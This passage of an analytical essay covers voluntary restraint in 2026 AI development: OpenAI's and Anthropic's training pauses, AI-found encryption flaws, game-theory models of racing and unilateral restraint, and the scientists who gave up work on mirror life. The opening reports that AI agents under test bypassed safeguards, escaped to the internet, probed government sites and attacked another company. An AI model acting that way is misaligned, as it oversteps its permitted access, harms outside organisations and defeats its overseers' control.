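OpenAI paused training before Anthropic did. It stopped for two weeks in late July 2026, after AI agents it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August it announced better security and monitoring. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), the company disclosed on September 25 that an internal model had again bypassed its safeguards five days earlier and gained unauthorized access to the internet, and it paused training a second time.

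The second pause went further than most of the restraint in earlier cases. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wrote that the company had also stopped running its most capable models. While this lasted, neither OpenAI nor the public could use them. Google, by contrast, had continued to use language models in its own products while it withheld its chatbot.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at eleven days, which dates its start to the day of the incident, but only six of those days followed the public announcement.

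These pauses were responses to failures. A company whose agents have attacked other organizations has to do something, and stopping may also limit its legal and political trouble. The July pause and the resulting controls did not prevent the September incident, so either two weeks was too short to fix the underlying problem or OpenAI made the wrong repairs.

Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at a staff meeting in early September, Sam Altman had discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies. No joint pause followed. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Stopping a training run might have freed some computing power, although nobody has shown that this influenced the decision.

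President Trump did not want the industry to slow down. After agreeing with President Xi Jinping of China that month to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Anthropic also stopped some training over the summer, after its own models had taken unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to product work. Fortune (2026) dates the first transfers to April, the month of the Mythos announcement.

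### The warning from employees

*Scoop*, an Axios report of November 24 (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at both companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to go beyond a short pause and stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

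The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to call a reporter. But neither company denied that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

One idea in the debate was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only limited products based on them. Anthropic's spokesperson objected, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The summer's incidents support that, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and withholding them from customers had protected nobody from what they did during testing. Not selling a model can reduce the danger of customers misusing it, but a company that fears what the model might do by itself also has to consider whether to train it and how to use it internally.

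### Anthropic's delays of November

Amodei announced several forms of restraint in his essay of November 30, and news coverage tended to confuse them. For example, the six-week delay applied to the pretraining of the next model and was separate from the restrictions on finished models, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to a model's public release.

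| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers are better at catching misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and improved its monitoring |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

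Amodei said the main reasons for the first delay were to secure the weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that these transfers made the pause more than a delay. That seems right, because even if a training run starts in January, the people who would have improved it may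 still be working on something else.

Anthropic's reason for the delay closely resembled the promise it had dropped. It waited because it wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had" for the next generation of models. Version 3.0 probably did not require the delay. Its appendix calls for one if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all its competitors are careful, but Amodei wrote in the same essay that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

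Williams and Freund were too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would ever pause, though a six-week delay to one stage of training is much smaller than the open-ended stop the 2023 policy described. Anthropic still held back after dropping its promise, but it now decides for how long, and nobody outside the company can hold it to a particular standard in January.

One of the laws Amodei now proposes would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. It would require everyone to do roughly what Anthropic promised in 2023 to do alone. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

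### First signs of the cost

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened on November 30. They closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That was 28 percent above the price at which Anthropic had sold them to the public eleven days earlier.

The shares may have risen for reasons other than the delay, so the rise does not show that investors liked it. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some buyers may have cared more about how powerful its models were. The delay was also not entirely new, because a spokesperson had mentioned it to Axios six days before. Shares that have traded for less than two weeks also tend to move a lot. Still, the rise shows that announcing a delay need not frighten investors.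 A cautious executive might have doubted that after Google lost $100 billion in market value over a chatbot's mistake.

The ground lost to competitors is harder to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is half the gap. By his account, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks in 2025.

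But all these comparisons assume that Anthropic loses the full six weeks. It can continue its other research, improve its existing models and use the computers for something else. How much later the next model arrives will depend on what its researchers learn before January.

No competitor is known to have delayed a training run in response. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, Axios reported,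 but supporting a general slowdown is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing one's own model.

It is too early to say whether the delay worked. Anthropic does not yet know if its security and alignment will be good enough by January, and it has set no date for resuming general releases. Outsiders will also have trouble telling whether rivals gained ground because of these six weeks or would have gained it anyway.

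### Too small, or too convenient

The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's six-week delay matters less than its 14-day experiment. In the group's model, the late pretraining run adds only two or three days of delay. Lifland reports that a 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The repeated wait probably has a larger effect because it slows every step of a process in which each model helps build the next, while the late training run happens only once.

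Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume companies apply the wait to every small improvement. A company could weaken the rule considerably by deciding a new model was not a significant advance.

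The disagreement over days stems from a disagreement about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland expects that making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. A series of short delays could be enough if Amodei is right about the difficulty, but not if Lifland is, however well Anthropic uses them.

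In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei hopes Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers, and competitors copy those practices. Mowshowitz agreed that some copying happens, but argued that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. He also considered Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so a rival that matched them would still be unsafe.

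The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had organized a statement on November 18 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers cited the promise that Anthropic had dropped in February. The statement came out before Amodei announced the six-week delay, but it shows that withdrawing the promise damaged the company's reputation among people who might otherwise have supported it. Nolan described the November measures as partly an attempt to address such concerns.

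Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford mandatory tests and audits more easily than a start-up can. But it doesn't fit some details of the plan well, such as Amodei's wish to let states pass stricter laws than Congress and his opposition to letting compliance with the rules protect companies from lawsuits. The criticism also applies better to the proposed law than to the delay, which binds only Anthropic.

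### The cryptographic weaknesses

The rumours about encryption had some basis. On December 2 the US government disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from that day. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, which it issued alone, the NSA described a "significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information secret. A threat can be significant without being immediate, so the notices may not conflict, but they left the public unsure how worried to be.

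Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement three days later that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so a software patch like those for the flaws Mythos Preview found would not be enough, and people will have to replace the affected methods. The US government's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

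The companies withheld both their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Withholding the names makes it harder for attackers to know where to look and for everyone else to decide what to replace first. Bitcoin owners, for example, rely on a type of mathematics called elliptic curves to prove that a payment is theirs, and the companies did not disclose whether it is affected.

Announcing that the weaknesses exist also reveals useful information, as Howard had pointed out about GPT-2 in 2019. Any laboratory with a strong enough model now knows that searching for them is worthwhile. But the companies could hardly have persuaded banks and governments to rush an expensive change without explaining why, so the partial disclosure was probably a sensible compromise.

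No one knows how much time the secrecy has gained. Two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, which suggests that a third could do the same once it has similar models. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027, starting with the critical ones, but much of the rest of the internet will probably take longer. The change also can't protect messages that someone has already copied to decrypt later.

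The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and described looking for weaknesses as best practice, because people come to trust a cryptographic system after many attempts to break it have failed. It is not publicly known whether they have privately agreed to any part of the request. If they have, any pause would be only partly voluntary, like the later stages of the restriction on Mythos.

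Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued that week against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making them. She favoured careful disclosure, so her objection to slowing the research is compatible with keeping the methods secret for now.

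Goldwasser's argument is strongest if adversaries are close behind. If they are years away, a pause could give everyone time to change their cryptography before they learned how to attack it. The two separate discoveries are some evidence that the gap is small, but both came from American companies with the strongest models, so they are weak evidence about laboratories elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement. They may well be right to agree with her, but they also have an obvious interest in being allowed to continue.

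## The arguments for and against acting alone

The most common argument against holding back is that somebody else will do the work anyway, and Goldwasser's objection to slowing cryptography research is a version of it. Joliot used the argument in 1939, the students who copied GPT-2 used it in 2019, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. If they are right, restraint only changes who develops the capability first. It may even make the outcome worse, because a careful organization that falls behind loses customers, researchers and influence over the rules, and the lead passes to competitors who worry less about the danger.

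### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose laboratories A and B must each decide whether to wait or to race towards a dangerous technology. The numbers rank the outcomes for each laboratory, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | B waits | B races |
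|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If laboratory B waits, laboratory A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1, the worst result, by waiting alone. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both waited.

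*Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this reasoning to people who think a country or company should race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. The paper disputes the ranking, arguing that racing sacrifices safety for speed, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

A small change in the ranking produces a different game. Suppose racing is so dangerous, even for a laboratory that races alone, that each laboratory would prefer that both wait. The 3s and 4s in the table then change places. Each laboratory should now wait if it expects the other to wait, and race only if it expects the other to race. If one laboratory convincingly waits first, it can lead its rival to wait too, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the rival would take advantage by racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues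 (2026) argue along these lines in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A bigger danger does not always make rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it. Investment theory normally advises waiting when a mistake would be costly and irreversible, but in this model the competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. The size of the catastrophe gives a company a reason to hold back only if the company thinks its own racing makes the catastrophe more likely. Much of the disagreement over acting alone is about whether a particular company's racing does make it more likely.

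### A model of racing and safety

In practice laboratories also decide how careful to be while they race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this choice for teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Their assumptions are simple:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
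- The team with the highest c − s finishes first. It succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds.

The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. If µ is small, a weak team can easily win by taking fewer precautions.

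Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

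s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety, if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas for µ = 1, where dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in skill.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
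| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger here. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because the winner will probably be very capable and won't need to cut corners on safety.

In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, an AI race is, surprisingly, more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team's safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, so a team with a close rival takes few precautions. The model predicts behaviour like OpenAI's hurry to launch ChatGPT after hearing rumours of Claude. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, but they note that keeping capabilities secret can hinder trust.

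"Racing to the Precipice" does not calculate what happens if one team decides to be completely safe on its own, but its assumptions allow the calculation. Take two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), in a race where capability matters as much as skimping on safety (µ = 1). If neither team knows anything about capabilities, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If team A then switches to complete safety and B doesn't notice, A gives up most of its chance of winning for a small gain in safety, which is the case against acting alone. A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 percent, while the chance of disaster falls only to about 44 percent.

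But suppose B knows what A has done and believes A will stick to it. B can now win while taking more care, and its best choice is s = 0.82. The chance of disaster drops to about 12 percent. A is also better off, because it now wins a third of the time with no disasters, whereas before it won half the time and half of those wins were disasters. Rivals are therefore less careful when they know a competitor is close, but can be more careful when they know it is being careful.

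This result is fragile. B has to trust the promise, so one with an escape clause would have less effect. With five teams, the other four would still be racing one another. The model also assumes that whoever finishes first wins everything, which doesn't fit chatbots, where Google recovered from a late start. That assumption may fit better for a technology that lets its first owner shut everyone else out.

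### Whether rivals follow an example

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on competitors copying a careful company. If several adopt the same practice, regulators can require it, which is easier than inventing a rule.

There is some evidence of such copying. The Grover team copied OpenAI's staged release, and eleven companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's first scaling policy. But those practices required fairly little sacrifice. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's six-week training delay, a much larger sacrifice. Companies are probably most likely to follow an example when they give up little by doing so, which is also when a company risks least by going first.

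Even if no other organization holds back, a delay can help people who prepare during it. Mozilla patched Firefox while Mythos Preview was restricted. Lawmakers, by contrast, made little use of the years when Google withheld face recognition.

### Technologies that people gave up

The claim that somebody will always build a technology has often been wrong. On Verfassungsblog, Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, and finds that they abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", weapons meant to spread radioactive material. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

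AI Impacts also cites nuclear power, which many countries have restricted even where doing so costs them tens of billions of dollars a year. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, made a similar argument in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Her examples include US regulators blocking human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although strep A infections kill about half a million people a year.

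These examples refute the idea that a valuable technology always gets built. They are better evidence that societies can refuse a technology than that a single company can, because few of them involve one party acting alone. Regulators stopped the vaccine trials and made nuclear plants expensive. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons often had allies to protect them or were under pressure from stronger states. Teller's giant bomb had little military use, since much smaller ones could already destroy a city.

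According to Maas, unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology needed a long development programme with an uncertain result and nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He finds these conditions weak or absent for AI, so he treats restraint as a backup strategy, not a reliable plan.

AI Impacts gives two more reasons its cases may not apply to AI. Inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Also, to someone worried about nuclear waste, two plants are about twice as bad as one, so a policy that stops most plants achieves most of its aim. Stopping most dangerous AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger everyone.

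One of its findings does support restraint. When countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so the technology improved more slowly. Keeping a product off the market can therefore delay better versions of it. Withholding a model probably delays progress less in AI, because a company can keep learning from a model that only its own staff use.

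### The unilateralist's curse

The more organizations have a capability, the less one of them can achieve by withholding it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this is a problem even if nobody is greedy or careless. Several scientists who all want what is best for the world might each be able to publish a dangerous result. Each estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, and some of the estimates are wrong. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic scientist decides for all of them. The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

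Suppose that publishing really would be a mistake, and that each of n scientists has a chance p of wrongly deciding to do it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five scientists each independently have a 20 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent. If one of them decides never to publish, it falls only to 59 percent. With two scientists, the same decision would cut the chance from 36 to 20 percent. One party's restraint protects the public only while all the others also hold back, so it does much more good when there are few others.

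Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people defer to the group in such situations. If the five scientists took a majority vote, they would publish by mistake only about 6 percent of the time. Breit's committee on fission papers and Berg's committee on recombinant DNA both replaced separate decisions with a collective one.

The principle also restrains someone who is right when the majority is wrong. A reply on a discussion forum, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. Another, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people who know about the curse can allow for it. For example, a scientist who notices that four capable colleagues have kept quiet should take their silence as evidence that publishing is a bad idea.

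That correction works for people who only want to get the answer right. A company that expects to profit from a release has a reason to attribute its rivals' silence to something else, such as timidity. Competition therefore makes the curse worse than in the original argument, which assumes everyone is altruistic.

### An example with numbers

An invented case combines these considerations. A company has a model that criminals could use to attack hospitals, and is thinking of withholding it for 12 months. A rival will have an equivalent model after 4 months. Each month that hospitals have to prepare before criminals can get such a model prevents $50 million of harm. Each month off the market costs the company $25 million in profit. There is a 10 percent chance that the rival will also wait until the 12 months are over.

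On average the hospitals get 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 months to prepare. That prevents $240 million of harm, while the company gives up 12 × $25 million = $300 million. Holding back loses by $60 million. But changing any one of the four numbers can reverse the answer:

| Change | Harm prevented | Profit lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240 million | $300 million | −$60 million |
| The rival needs 6 months instead of 4 | $330 million | $300 million | +$30 million |
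| A month of preparation prevents $65 million of harm | $312 million | $300 million | +$12 million |
| The company loses only $15 million a month | $240 million | $180 million | +$60 million |
| The chance that the rival follows is 30 percent | $320 million | $300 million | +$20 million |

The result in the last row holds only if there is one rival. If there are three, and each independently follows 30 percent of the time, the chance that all three follow is under 3 percent, and holding back is the worse choice by about $89 million.

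The company could also avoid most of the loss by releasing its model as soon as a rival does. Even if nobody follows its example, it holds back for 4 months, prevents $200 million of harm and gives up $100 million. Google and Anthropic both behaved roughly like this when ChatGPT appeared. But a rival has less reason to wait if it knows the company will release as soon as it does. With these figures, a firm promise to wait the full year does better than the flexible policy only if the promise makes the rival more than 50 percent likely to follow.

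The calculation counts a dollar of lost profit the same as a dollar of harm to the public, which favors the company. Much of the lost profit would go to the rival, so society would not lose all of it, although honest customers would also have to do without the model. If the hospitals do nothing with the extra time, the delay prevents no harm and is not worth the money, however long it lasts.

### Mirror life: stopping before anyone can start

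Mirror life is a different test of these arguments because the scientists who gave it up did so long before anyone could build it. Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse every such molecule at once.

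Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. It could then infect people, animals and crops, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. A few drugs might work, but nobody could treat every threatened species.

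In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries published an analysis in *Science* and a long technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders to make clear that they would not support attempts, according to a press report reposted by GMWatch. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, notes that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota.

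These scientists gave up a research goal, and perhaps some grants and fame, but no product. Nobody was close to succeeding, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first mirror organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. The main practical use of mirror bacteria would be to manufacture mirror molecules, some of which might make longer-lasting medicines, but WHO thinks chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without the bacteria. In terms of the hospital example, the time to imitation is very long and the monthly loss is close to zero.

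#### Who disagrees

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work, and thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He thinks ordinary drug-resistant germs are probably the greater threat.

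Perrin's objections concern medicine more than ecology, and a good antibiotic would not protect forests or wild animals. WHO also expects most existing antibiotics to fail, and thinks that making and distributing new ones quickly would be very hard. Still, he is right that much of the evidence is indirect, since nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. If his objections prove correct, the world will have lost little by waiting, because the benefits of mirror bacteria are small.

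虎嗅网 reported that other scientists accept the danger but think it is too early for a ban. The hardest disagreement is over which preliminary research should stop. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a later warning and co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, says that mirror molecules are "very useful and not very dangerous", while mirror bacteria are the reverse. Research that could help both drug makers and someone trying to build a mirror organism falls between the two and is harder to judge. Oehm wants a line well short of the final step, because a line just before it leaves no room for error. An earlier line would also stop more useful work.

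#### From promises to rules

Several American funders soon said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed a statement against creating it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to ECOticias. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that falling costs could widen the range of people who might try.

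The US funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms, but it does not bind privately funded laboratories, and the government left purely computational work mostly unrestricted. As of September, no government had banned mirror life by law.

Some people have begun to use the time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, offers grants to study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work, without making anything close to a mirror bacterium. These studies could settle part of the dispute with Perrin. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms.

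It is too early to call this a success for voluntary restraint. Nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by 2026, so the promises have not yet stopped anyone who was able to build one. The promises will become less reliable as more laboratories gain the necessary skills, because of the unilateralist's curse. A secret weapons programme could also ignore them, as the Soviet Union's did after the recombinant DNA moratorium.

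The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action. Proposals under discussion include a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, suggests starting with a global moratorium on research intended to create mirror cells. No group is known to be doing such research now, so hardly anyone would have to give anything up.
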